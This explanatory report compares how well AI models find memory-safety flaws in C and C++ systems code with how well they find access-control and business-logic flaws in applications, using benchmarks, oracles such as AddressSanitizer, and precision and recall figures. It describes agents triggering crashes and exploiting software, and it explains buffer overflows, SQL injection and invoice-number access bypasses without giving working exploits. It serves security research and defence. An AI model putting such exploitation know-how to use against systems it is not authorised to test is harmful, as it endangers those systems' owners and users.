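# Are AI models better at finding flaws in low-level systems code than in application and business logic?

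## The claim and the kinds of flaw it compares

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone use a program in a way its owners wanted to prevent, such as reading another person's mail or taking over a phone. People have long searched for these flaws by hand and with automated tools. In 2026, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, began to find them in very large numbers. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, and Google's Chrome team reported a huge rise in bug fixes. OpenSSF (2026), an open-source software security foundation, attributes that rise to reports from AI.

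A common claim is that AI models are good at finding memory errors in systems code but bad at finding flaws in application code. Systems code means operating-system kernels, browsers, language engines, firmware and the libraries they depend on, much of it written in C and C++. Application code is the code of a particular service, such as a shop, a bank portal or an admin panel, where the typical flaw is a missing permission check or a business rule that customers can abuse.

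Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, comes close to this position. He describes easy bugs as those that need no "social context", meaning an understanding of the software's purpose and of who should have which permissions. His classic example is memory corruption. For the hard kind, he imagines a medical database that only doctors with US citizenship may consult, but the program also admits nurse practitioners with US citizenship. The rule appears nowhere in the code, so neither a person nor a model could detect the flaw from the code alone. This argument is about missing information, so it would hold even for a perfect model, and it is not a measure of how well today's models perform.

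Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, takes nearly the opposite view of permission checks. In an interview for *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026), he said that language models are especially good at spotting inconsistencies, and that a missing check often shows up as one because similar endpoints (addresses where a service accepts requests) have the check. He said his team started with these flaws partly for that reason and partly because he had previously worked on identity products.

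### Finding, exploiting and fixing

Most definitions in the *vulnerability* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, describe a weakness that somebody could exploit or trigger. *Vulnerability* from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of security reports, defines the term more usefully for this report, as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy". Code is faulty only relative to some rule, which may be unwritten. Stöckli gives the example of a library function that executes commands. The function is fine if executing commands is the library's purpose, but it is an exploitable vulnerability if that is an unintended side effect and untrusted data can reach it.

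Finding a vulnerability means identifying the faulty code or behaviour and explaining why it is faulty. Exploiting it means building an input, or a series of requests, that makes use of the fault. How much more work exploitation takes depends on the flaw. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that an attack on a simple web flaw often takes only a few lines of code, whereas an attack on a memory error may require arranging the program's memory beforehand and getting round defences that are not in the faulty code. CSET judged that the models available at the time could not write the harder kind of exploit in one go.

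That judgement is now out of date. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) opens by saying that AI can find and exploit bugs "easily". Anthropic's figures, relayed in HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, show that finding and exploiting bugs need not improve at the same pace. Across roughly a thousand open-source projects, Claude Opus 4.6 caused about 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity and reached the third level once. The stronger Claude Mythos caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, about twice as many, and also took full control of ten fully patched programs, so a count of flaws found would have missed most of the change between the models.

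Fixing a flaw is another separate skill, because the repair must remove the fault and leave everything else working. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* cites a study by the software company 1Password of complex flaws, which required changes to several files, functions or code paths. Models fully repaired these flaws without materially changing the application's behaviour 26.0% of the time. Wheeler also cites a later review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which objected to some of the study's prompts and found that 86% of the patches blocked the supplied exploit. Both figures can be right, because blocking one exploit is easier than making a full repair.

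### Four kinds of flaw

A memory-safety flaw is an error that lets a program read or write memory it should not. Suppose a program opens image files, each of which includes a number for the length of its caption. The program sets aside 64 bytes for the caption, then copies the number of bytes given in the file without checking that they fit. If that number is 500, the program overwrites the next 436 bytes of memory. This is called a buffer overflow. Another common form is use after free, in which the program releases a block of memory and then keeps using it. C and C++ leave such checks largely to the programmer. According to *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026), memory-safety defects remain the largest class of serious vulnerabilities in C and C++ code.

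An injection flaw lets user input run as a command, a database query or a script. For example, a shop's search page might build its database query by pasting the customer's text between two quotation marks. If the text contains a quotation mark, that mark closes the quoted part early, and the database treats whatever follows as instructions. An injection flaw has a place where outside text enters (the source), a place where it gets executed (the sink), and a path between them. Automated tools can search for this pattern in any program.

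Broken access control is a missing or incorrect check of whether a user may perform a given action on a given object. For example, an accounting site might show invoice 1041 at a web address ending in 1041. The page checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to them, so they can change the number to 1042 and read someone else's invoice. This form of the flaw is called insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses kept by the non-profit MITRE, defines it as a failure to stop one user from reaching another's record "by modifying the key value identifying the data".

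*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions a sound authorization check must meet. The check must run before the access takes effect, on the same path through the code, and test the logged-in user's permission for the specific object. It must also end the request if it fails and be strong enough for the action, since permission to read a record does not include permission to delete it. Each of these conditions fails in practice. The check can also take many forms, such as a comparison of owners, a query that returns only the user's own rows, a permission function deep in another file, or a gate that admits only administrators. The paper therefore observes that an authorization flaw, unlike an injection, has no fixed shape for a rule to describe.

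A business-logic flaw breaks a rule that belongs to one application's users, resources or workflow. Suppose a shop issues a 10% discount code meant to be used once per order, but the checkout applies the discount each time the customer enters the code. Entering it ten times cuts a €100 order to about €35. Nothing crashes, no text runs as a command, and the customer is allowed to use the checkout. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a flaw as a legitimate operation that violates only "an application-specific security relation". If another shop allowed customers to use a discount code repeatedly on one order, the same checkout software would be correct there.

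The last two kinds overlap, and authors draw the line between them differently. *Business logic vulnerability*, from the application-security non-profit OWASP, separates business-logic flaws from broken or missing controls such as access checks. Yang, Xu and colleagues sort flaws into three tiers by how specific the broken rule is to the application, and many access-control flaws then count as business logic. Two studies that use the same label may therefore have tested different kinds of flaw.

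OWASP's *Behavioral problems* warns that people too often use "business logic" for any vulnerability that automatic scanning cannot find. If the term is used that way, the claim that machines are poor at business logic is true by definition, and we would learn nothing about language models from it.

### Where the code sits and whose rule it breaks

The claim conflates where a flaw is, in systems code or the application layer, with the kind of rule it breaks. A universal rule is one every program should follow, such as never reading freed memory. An application-specific rule, such as allowing only one discount per order, applies only because the software's owners want it. Either kind of rule can be broken in either location, so there are four combinations.

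| | Universal rule | Application-specific rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Systems code** | An image library copies more bytes than it set aside room for | A browser gives one website's data to a process it reserves for another site |
| **Application layer** | A shop's search box lets a customer's text run as a database command | A checkout accepts a one-per-order discount code ten times |

The invoice page belongs at the bottom right, though less clearly than the discount code does. Most businesses let customers see only their own invoices, so a reader could guess that rule. But exceptions, such as letting an accountant see all of a client's invoices, depend on the business.

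Some browsers run each website in a separate process so that a hostile page cannot access other sites' data. A flaw can defeat this separation without misusing memory. It is then a logic flaw, meaning that the code runs without fault but breaks a rule the software should follow, in this case the browser makers' rule that sites stay separate. Drescher (2026), in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, uses such bypasses as a case study and notes that attention is shifting to logic flaws as memory-safe languages like Rust spread.

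The popular claim compares the top left of the table with the bottom right. If models do better at the top left, the cause could be the location, the rule or both, and only the other two cells can separate them. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code for 21 known logic flaws in libraries such as the database engine SQLite. The model rediscovered 11 from the code alone, and 20 when the researchers also told it the rule that each flaw broke. The code and the model stayed the same, so location cannot explain the difference. The sample is small, but the result suggests that knowing the rule matters a great deal, even in systems code.

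### How models look for flaws

Most serious attempts use an agent, a language model that works with tools in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers on the subject, describes a loop in which the agent observes the current state, chooses an action such as running a scanner, carries it out, and reasons about the result before choosing again.

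An agent can look for flaws by reading source code. It opens files, identifies a possible flaw and follows the data from function to function. The GitHub team has its agent first list the program's components, entry points and user actions, and record what most of them are for. The agent can then compare the code with that record when it searches for flaws. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as conflicts with the implicit rules that govern how software should work, so anyone reading code to find one has to work out those rules first.

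An agent can also test a running program. It receives an address and perhaps a user account, sends requests and studies the replies. It has no source code in black-box testing and a read-only copy in grey-box testing. To test the invoice page, the agent would log in as one customer and ask for another's invoice.

A third use builds on fuzzing, the older technique of feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for crashes. CSET describes how a model can study a library, write the small programs that pass inputs to it, prepare the first inputs, run the fuzzer and interpret the results. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that you can now ask an ordinary coding agent to crash a program and "it more or less will succeed". A crash is a convenient target because it shows that a flaw was triggered. A flaw that lets customers stack discounts doesn't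 crash the program, so the tester needs another oracle, meaning a way to check whether the flaw was really triggered.

### What "stronger" could mean

To call models stronger on one kind of flaw could mean that they miss fewer of them. The measure of this is recall, the share of real flaws that a model found. It could also mean fewer false reports, which precision measures: the share of a model's reports that are real. Take a program with 20 real flaws, and a model that files 30 reports, 12 of them correct. Its recall is 12/20, or 60%, and its precision is 12/30, or 40%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

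F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.48

A more cautious model that files only 5 reports, all correct, has a precision of 100%, a recall of 25% and an F1 of 0.40. The two F1 scores are fairly close, but the models would suit different users. A volunteer maintainer with one free evening would want the cautious model, while a bank about to launch a new portal would probably want the other.

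Measuring recall requires knowing how many real flaws the code contains, and nobody knows that for live software. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the security vendor Echo ran three leading models over the same three open-source projects. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct issues by removing repeats, unreachable code, documented behaviour and false alarms. Because Echo removed repeats as well as false alarms, 121/446 is not a measure of precision. Of the 121 issues, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three. That makes 143 detections, or about 48 per model, which is roughly 39% of the issues. If all 121 are real, average recall is at most about 39%, and lower if all three models missed any flaws. OpenSSF also advises developers to run AI repeatedly because a single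 run will probably miss things that later runs would find.

A model can also easily get high recall by flagging everything. Yang, Kang and colleagues guard against this with 69 pairs, each containing the vulnerable and repaired versions of an endpoint, so a model that flags everything raises a false alarm on every repaired version.

"Better" can also mean a lower cost per flaw, which is total spending, including the hours people spend checking reports, divided by the number of confirmed flaws. *Look Here, Then Decide* calls frontier models expensive to apply to thousands of projects, because each investigation needs many model calls and tool runs. A model could therefore have higher recall than another and still cost more per confirmed flaw.

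The comparison might instead be with human experts. In *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), published by ISRG, the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, Josh Aas doubts that human researchers would now be more effective than models at reducing the vulnerabilities in a body of code. He adds that models still commonly misjudge how severe or exploitable a flaw is. This is an experienced practitioner's untested opinion, and it does not distinguish between kinds of flaw.

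The last comparison, with older tools, is the most likely to mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a traditional scanner finds 5 of 100 missing permission checks and 30 of 100 memory errors, while a model finds 45 and 80. The model finds nine times as many missing permission checks as the scanner and fewer than three times as many memory errors, but it still finds a much smaller share of the missing permission checks. Two people can therefore read these results correctly and reach opposite conclusions about where models are stronger, depending on whether they look at the relative improvement over scanners or at the share of flaws found.

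Real figures make the first half of this picture plausible. Konstantinov reported in slides for the 2025 Black Hat Europe security conference that static scanners, which examine code without running it, detected none of a set of realistic flaws in Python web code. The set included code that checks permission on one object and then acts on another. Yang, Kang and colleagues found that a language model given the code of their 69 vulnerable endpoints, with no further help, reported 46.7% of them on average. The two test sets differ, so the gap between 0% and 46.7% is only a rough guide to how much better models are than scanners. Neither set contained memory errors, so neither can show whether the same model would find a larger share of the flaws in a C library.

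## Why some flaws are easier to confirm than others

The usual explanation for the claimed gap in AI models' performance concerns checking reported flaws, not finding them. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the underlying difficulty. For a given input, someone or something has to distinguish the program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour, and when no automatic test can do this, a person must.

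1. A search for flaws goes better when the searcher has a reliable test of success.
2. Memory errors have such a test, and it works on any program.
3. Broken business rules have no such test, because a request that breaks one looks like any other successful request.
4. Models should therefore do better on memory errors than on broken business rules.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had their agent check each suspected flaw by running the program. When the test is reliable, a wrong guess wastes only some computing time. The team ran its agent on the OpenBSD operating system about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and got several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious one cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Searching this way makes sense only if sorting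 the output takes little effort.

### A general test for memory errors

The best-known test for memory errors is a tool called AddressSanitizer, which Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues describe in *AddressSanitizer* (2012). It keeps a compact map of the program's memory, called shadow memory, in which each byte describes eight bytes of real memory. A value of 0 means the program may use all eight bytes, a value from 1 to 7 means it may use only that many, and a negative value means it may use none. The compiler inserts a check before each read or write. The check looks up the matching byte in the map and stops the program with an error report if the access is not allowed.

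AddressSanitizer's checks don't depend on what a program is for. In the image program that sets aside 64 bytes for a caption and then copies in 500, the tool surrounds the 64 bytes with strips of off-limits memory called redzones. The program stops when the copy runs into the redzone at byte 65. For use after free, the tool marks the released block as off limits and delays its reuse, so a later access hits marked memory.

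An alarm from AddressSanitizer is almost always right. Serebryany and colleagues say that the tool has no false positives, and LLVM's current documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, makes an exception only for an extra check on data containers. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 proved real.

A clean result from the tool is much less conclusive than an error report. The tool can miss an access that skips over the redzone into another valid block, or an access to a released block that the program has already reused. It also checks only what happens on a particular run, so somebody still has to find an input that triggers the flaw. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues give an example from CGIF, a library for GIF images whose code relied on compressed data never being larger than the original. Claude found the flaw by working out when the compression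 algorithm breaks that assumption, then built a file that triggered the overflow, and the automatic test confirmed it. Tests that ran every line and every branch of the library could still have missed the flaw.

A confirmed memory error does not come with a reliable severity rating either. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that 14 of 27 findings had the wrong severity rating, 13 of them too high, but Carlini and colleagues' contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. The samples differ, and severity depends partly on how people deploy the software, which is hard to determine from the source code.

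The test also helps only when reporters run it. In *SoK*, a survey of AI vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that the share of reports that proved valid ranged from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL. Both projects are written largely in C, so reporters could have run AddressSanitizer on either. Differences in the models used and in how much care reporters took probably explain much of the gap.

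Memory errors do not seem especially easy to judge by reading code. Their advantage comes from running the program, as one would expect from the oracle argument. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, a 2026 review of Intel's technology for isolating virtual machines, the reviewers used Google's Gemini to search C code for memory errors and logic bugs. They had it repeat the search and validate each report several times, but did not have it generate inputs to trigger the flaws. Sorting real reports from plausible wrong ones became the "fundamental bottleneck". Gemini sometimes overlooked a bounds check directly before the array access it had flagged. Cloudflare, writing about its use of Mythos Preview, likewise saw more false positives in projects written in memory-unsafe languages, perhaps because such code has more places where an error looks possible.

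Both Anthropic teams focused on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify. Published results would therefore contain more memory errors even if models were equally good at finding other flaws.

### What checking costs

Suppose a model files 100 reports, of which 20 are real. These numbers, and those in the table below, are invented. If an expert needs 30 minutes to check each report, they will spend 50 hours on the batch, including 40 on false reports. If every real report comes with an input that triggers the flaw, an automatic test can pick out the 20 without any expert time.

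A team might also ask a second model to filter the reports before the expert sees them. If the filter keeps 16 of the 20 real reports and 20 of the 80 false ones, the expert has 36 reports to read.

| Method of checking | Expert hours | Real flaws confirmed | Expert hours per real flaw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Automatic test | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Expert reads every report | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Second model filters, then expert reads | 18 | 16 | 1.1 |

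The filter saves 32 hours but loses four real flaws, and the team would not know it had lost them. The automatic test works less well in practice than the table suggests. It misses any real flaw for which the model could not build a triggering input. If an expert also spends 30 minutes judging the severity of each confirmed flaw, the time in the first row rises to 10 hours.

When an expert reads every report, the time per real flaw is the time per report divided by precision:

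30 minutes / 0.20 = 150 minutes

The same calculation gives 10 hours per real flaw at curl, where 5% of reports are real. At wolfSSL, where 97% are real, it gives about 31 minutes, so an automatic test would save little time there beyond what experts spend reading real reports. Lacking a test therefore matters less as models make fewer false reports, but it still limits how many flaws can be confirmed, because an expert working 40 hours a week can read only 80 reports, however good they are.

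Thirty minutes is a reasonable guess. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, expert reviewers spent an average of one hour per bug. In *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, the security firm SRLabs recommends that teams not accept a finding as work until it comes with a minimal reproduction, a failing test, or an argument that untrusted input can reach the sensitive action.

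### Confirming a flaw that does not crash

A broken business rule doesn't cause a crash, but a model can still judge the code by reading it. Lbath and colleagues conclude that agents can now confirm or reject candidate flaws without human help, with about the precision of an expert. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings from Claude Mythos Preview, which is a serious objection to any claim that only a crash can confirm a flaw. But that figure isn't broken down by type of flaw, and Mythos Preview could run the programs it was examining, so the result is only weak evidence of how well models judge business rules by reading alone.

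A model that checks for a flaw by reading the code can confirm it for the wrong reason. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that correctly reported a use after free but gave the wrong cause, because it assumed that a certain function released the memory. A second model, acting as judge, missed the mistake because an outdated comment in the code misled it too. An engineer who trusted the explanation might have repaired the wrong thing. When a model verified the findings of *ABSENTIA* (2026), a system that finds missing permission checks, it confirmed 51% of them, a figure that reflects any errors the model made.

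*LogicHunter* (2026) looks for logic bugs in software for building AI agents, using a model as the oracle that decides whether odd behaviour is a real defect. The model's verdicts can vary between runs even with its randomness set to zero. Little is known about how often such oracles are wrong. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed 83 studies and found that 58 named invented or false output as a risk, while 44 reported observing it. None of the 83 used a model mainly to detect crashes, since ordinary tools already do that.

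### The two-account test

For missing permission checks, testers can build a check closer to AddressSanitizer. They make a request as one user, repeat it as another, and see whether the second user gets the first user's data. Autorize, a tool that Yang, Kang and colleagues cite, automates the repeat requests.

*AuthProbe* (2026) applies the method to recruitment software. The test requires a working copy of the application, at least two accounts, an existing object, and knowledge of who owns that object.

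You also need to know the application's own rule for who is entitled to it, including exceptions such as a customer's accountant. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a system that blocks forbidden requests to a running application. It gets some of this information from signed login tokens, which identify the user, and from links between database tables, which show ownership. If an invoice table links to a customer table, the system can determine which customer each invoice belongs to, but the link would not necessarily show that the customer's accountant also has access.

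The reply can also be misleading. Some services answer a refused request with a success code and a generic message, so AuthProbe's method requires the tester to confirm that the reply contains the other user's object. The reply to a request that changes data may not show whether the change was made, in which case the tester has to check the record afterwards. The test also finds only flaws that let one user see or change another user's data, so it would miss a flaw that lets a customer apply a discount ten times to their own order.

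Many broken rules can be tested for, but somebody must build the test for the application. The AnonVul benchmark includes tests of this kind for business rules. AddressSanitizer needs only a suitable build of the program and an input to run.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

A different explanation is that the model does not know the rule, which can happen even when the rule is easy to test. Once a shop's owner says that each order gets one discount, for example, a short script can test the checkout. In encryption software, the rule can be known but violations hard to detect. A public standard may say exactly which certificates a program must reject, yet accepting a forged one causes no crash.

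Saxe's medical database is the extreme case, because nothing in the code reveals who may use it. Most code reveals more about its intended behaviour. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can identify the purpose of a login function, and so can recognise a way to bypass it as a flaw. Maaz and colleagues had an agent infer rules from function names, comments, type annotations and documentation, then write tests that checked each rule on many inputs. The agent inferred that a random-number function in the NumPy library should return only positive numbers. Testing showed that it sometimes returned negative ones, and the maintainers accepted a fix.

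The agent produced 984 reports on Python packages. Of the 50 the researchers reviewed, 56% were valid bugs, and 32% were both valid and worth reporting. Among the reports a model had scored highest, 86% were valid. The bugs were of all kinds, not only security flaws, but the result shows that models can often infer a rule that nobody has stated for them.

Models can also infer the wrong rule. The agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because of differences between calendars. When a rule is ambiguous, only the people responsible for the software can decide what it means.

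An inferred rule can serve as a test even in systems code. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a system that makes a model write its assumptions into the program as checks and then uses a fuzzer to try to break them. In GPSD, software for satellite-navigation receivers, it inferred that the number of visible satellites must stay below the size of a fixed array. After maintainers fixed one overflow, ordinary memory-checking tools stopped reporting errors. The check for the inferred rule still failed, because about ten other parts of the program could set the number too high. Most of the rules that CODE-AUGUR recovers are local ones like this, such as limits on a number or an array. If the model has misunderstood the code, its check will contain the same mistake.

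Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give an example of this in *The proof is in the spec*. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original paper on the method, which had little to do with Etcd's own code, yet the result passed every check. Similarly, a model checking permissions might test an application against the rule that such applications usually follow, rather than the one its owners chose.

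### Worked examples in public records

The remaining explanation is that models learn more about memory errors from their training data. Public records contain many memory errors and their fixes, and the datasets used in vulnerability research have concentrated on them. An unchecked length also looks much the same in an image library as in a kernel, so one example can teach a model about many programs. Examples of missing permission checks may transfer less well because the correct check differs between applications.

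Models do use past examples. In Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, Claude failed to find anything by fuzzing or by reading the code. It then read the project's history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for places that still lacked it. Claude found that example during the search, so this case is not evidence about what the model had learned in training. Carlini and colleagues say they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is evidence against special training as the cause, but the public examples in ordinary training data could still have had an effect.

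The supply of examples is also less skewed toward low-level flaws than the explanation suggests. According to *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), missing authorization rose from ninth to fourth place in MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. Public cases are plentiful, but they may not state the rule that each application was meant to follow, in which case the problem is again the unwritten rule. Lack of practice alone also cannot explain why Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered far more past logic flaws once researchers told it which rules had been broken.

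### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations predict the same gap between memory errors and business-rule flaws. Their predictions differ more for logic flaws in systems code and for application flaws that have an automatic test.

| Explanation | Logic flaws in systems code | Application flaws with an automatic test |
|---|---|---|
| Models need a reliable test | Weak results, because nothing crashes | Strong results |
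| Models do not know the rule | Strong where a public standard states the rule, weaker elsewhere | Strong only where the model knows or can infer the rule |
| Models learn from worked examples | Weaker for flaws with few public examples | Strong for injection, weaker for flaws with few public examples |

Encryption libraries are a useful case because their rules are often public, but breaking a rule need not cause a crash. If models are good at finding flaws there without a purpose-built test, knowing the rule matters more than the oracle argument implies. If they do badly even when given the standard, the lack of a test is the better explanation.

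Injection flaws are less useful for choosing among the three explanations, because all three predict that models will do well at finding them. These flaws break a universal rule, a tester can often trigger them, and public examples are plentiful. Carlini and colleagues describe them as being "in the same spirit as memory corruption".

A better comparison would use application flaws with few public examples and give the model the same task with and without an automatic test. For a smart contract, a program that holds and transfers digital money, the test could measure the attacker's profit. If results improve with the test while the model's training and its information about the rules stay the same, the test caused the improvement. This is harder to arrange for permission checks, because a two-account test that lists who may see each record also gives the model the rule.

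## Memory errors in kernels, browsers and C libraries

Google runs two automated searches for flaws in V8, the engine in Chrome that executes the JavaScript code in web pages. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs, and BigSleep is an agent built on a language model. Both concentrate on newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually picks up a change within a few hours. BigSleep runs once a day, reviews the latest changes and writes a test program for each bug it finds. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared their results from April to September 2026 for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. The leader changes with each filter:

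| Reports counted | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---:|---:|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 45 | 37 |

Many of BigSleep's early reports concerned configuration, such as a mechanism that did not yet properly block unsafe settings. These faults were real but had little effect on security, and the first filter removes them. For the last row, Groß dropped reports that developers had marked as duplicates or intended behaviour, along with any that no code fix referred to. That removed 141 of Fuzzilli's 178 reports. One bug can crash V8 in slightly different places, and the reporting system may then file it more than once. In one case, the system opened a Fuzzilli report and closed it later the same day, most likely because a developer had fixed the same bug under another number.

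The two tools reported the same bug only 25% of the time. If that figure is a share of all the distinct bugs, both tools found about 16, BigSleep alone found 29 and Fuzzilli alone found 21. Matching reports this way tends to understate the overlap, probably because a tool cannot report a bug that developers have already fixed. Groß therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and found an overlap of roughly 60%. Even at 60%, each method finds many bugs that the other misses, and Groß recommends using both.

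The model's near tie with Fuzzilli is a better result than it sounds, because Fuzzilli is built only to test JavaScript engines and V8 already has a mature testing programme. On a C library with a basic fuzzer or none, a model would probably lead by more. Nobody can yet say which method is cheaper, because Google has worked to make its fuzzing system efficient but has not done the same for BigSleep.

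OpenSC, a program for reading smart cards, had a flaw of a kind that fuzzers tend to miss. The code joined several strings in a single buffer without checking that the result would fit. Carlini and colleagues report that fuzzers had seldom reached that line because an input has to meet many conditions first. Claude found the flaw by searching the code for functions that programmers often misuse. Fuzzers have a different advantage. They don't need a theory of why a program might fail, so they can trigger an interaction between two features that someone reading the code would never suspect. JavaScript engines are full of such interactions, which may explain much of what Fuzzilli found and BigSleep did not.

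### How an agent works through C code

An agent can't read a million lines with equal care, so it first needs a place to start. BigSleep starts from the latest code changes. Claude started from risky functions in OpenSC and from an old security fix in Ghostscript.

The agent next follows a length or a pointer through the code. In the image program that sets aside 64 bytes for a caption, it starts at the function that receives the file and works out which bytes of the file become the caption's length. It follows that number from function to function until the program uses it to copy data, checking along the way whether the program compares it with 64. For a use after free, the agent looks for the place where the program releases a block of memory, then for any other pointer that still leads to that block.

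If the agent finds no check, it writes a small test file and runs it through a build of the program that detects memory errors. If the program crashes, the report gives the kind of error, the line where it happened and the chain of function calls that led there. If nothing crashes, an earlier check may have rejected the file, or the length may be at a different position than the agent thought, so the agent changes the file and tries again.

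Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, read through 200 attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. In one successful attempt, the agent found a buffer overflow in GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program, followed the data through several source files, and built a minimal malformed image that triggered the flaw, all in 23 steps. Successful agents mostly searched by keyword and opened only the relevant passages. OpenHands, a framework that supplies a model with tools, tended to load entire files instead. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands completed 5.4% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code completed 10.6%, so the software around a model can nearly double its score.

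### Benchmarks built from known flaws

CyberGym contains about 1,500 past flaws from 188 projects. For each flaw, the agent gets the code and a written description, and it succeeds if it produces an input that crashes the version before the fix but not the version after it. This measures how well an agent can reproduce a flaw that somebody else has found, and the description may even name the faulty function.

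By that measure, the task is largely solved. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports June 2026 scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, reaches 84.5% when it runs in Claude Code. Anthropic had already turned to unknown flaws in real software by April because Claude Mythos Preview had mostly saturated its older benchmarks.

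CyberGym-E2E tests agents without giving them a description of the flaw. Its 920 flaws come from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, and span 139 projects, nearly all in C or C++. The median project has 613,000 lines of code, and the median fix changes seven lines. The agent gets the code, the tools to build it and a prompt to look for memory errors. It must write an input that crashes the program and a patch that stops the crash while the project's own tests still pass. Each attempt is limited to $10 and 90 minutes.

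| Model | Triggered a crash | Also produced a working patch | Patch also fixed the recorded flaw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Shi and colleagues treat the middle column as success, and it is for a maintainer, because a real flaw has been fixed. But many of these projects contain several flaws, and fixing any of them counts. The last column is closer to recall because it concerns one particular flaw, but 22.2% probably understates GPT-5.4's recall, since the agent had no reason to keep looking after its first success.

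Finding the flaw is much harder than repairing it. GPT-5.4 produced a working patch 87.1% of the time when the agent started with a crashing input and the crash report. Some patches only added a guard at the crashing line and left the cause in place, but the benchmark accepts them.

The scores do not seem to come from models remembering published flaws. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.4% of flaws disclosed before the end of its training data and 18.8% of those disclosed afterwards. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 21.7% and 13.0%, respectively. The difference for GPT-5.2 could easily be due to chance, although a test this small could also miss a real effect.

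### Harder targets: browser engines and the Linux kernel

The third benchmark, *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), contains 344 flaws from some of the most heavily defended code: 103 in V8, 104 in SpiderMonkey, which is Firefox's JavaScript engine, and 137 in the Linux kernel. The prompt names the source files to examine, the type of flaw and the kind of error to expect, but not the flaw's cause or an input that triggers it. The agent has 90 minutes per flaw and may not use a fuzzer, so it has to reason from the code.

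A crash alone does not count as success, because the agent might have hit a different bug. The grading system runs each input on the vulnerable, repaired and latest versions, and a language model then judges whether the crash matches the intended flaw. CyberGym's before-and-after rule is simpler, but it would have rejected 204 of the 464 correct solutions, in some cases because the repaired version still crashed from a related bug. Lee and colleagues checked the model's important verdicts by hand and corrected its few mistakes.

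| Target | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, finished runs only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linux kernel | 77.4% | 52.6% | 39.4% | 91.2% |
| V8 | 47.6% | 35.0% | 22.3% | 61.1% |
| SpiderMonkey | 44.2% | 25.0% | 27.9% | 58.1% |

GPT-5.5 solved 58.4% overall. Claude ran out of time on most flaws, and the last column excludes those runs. That column probably overstates Claude's ability, since the runs that finish are likely to be the easier ones.

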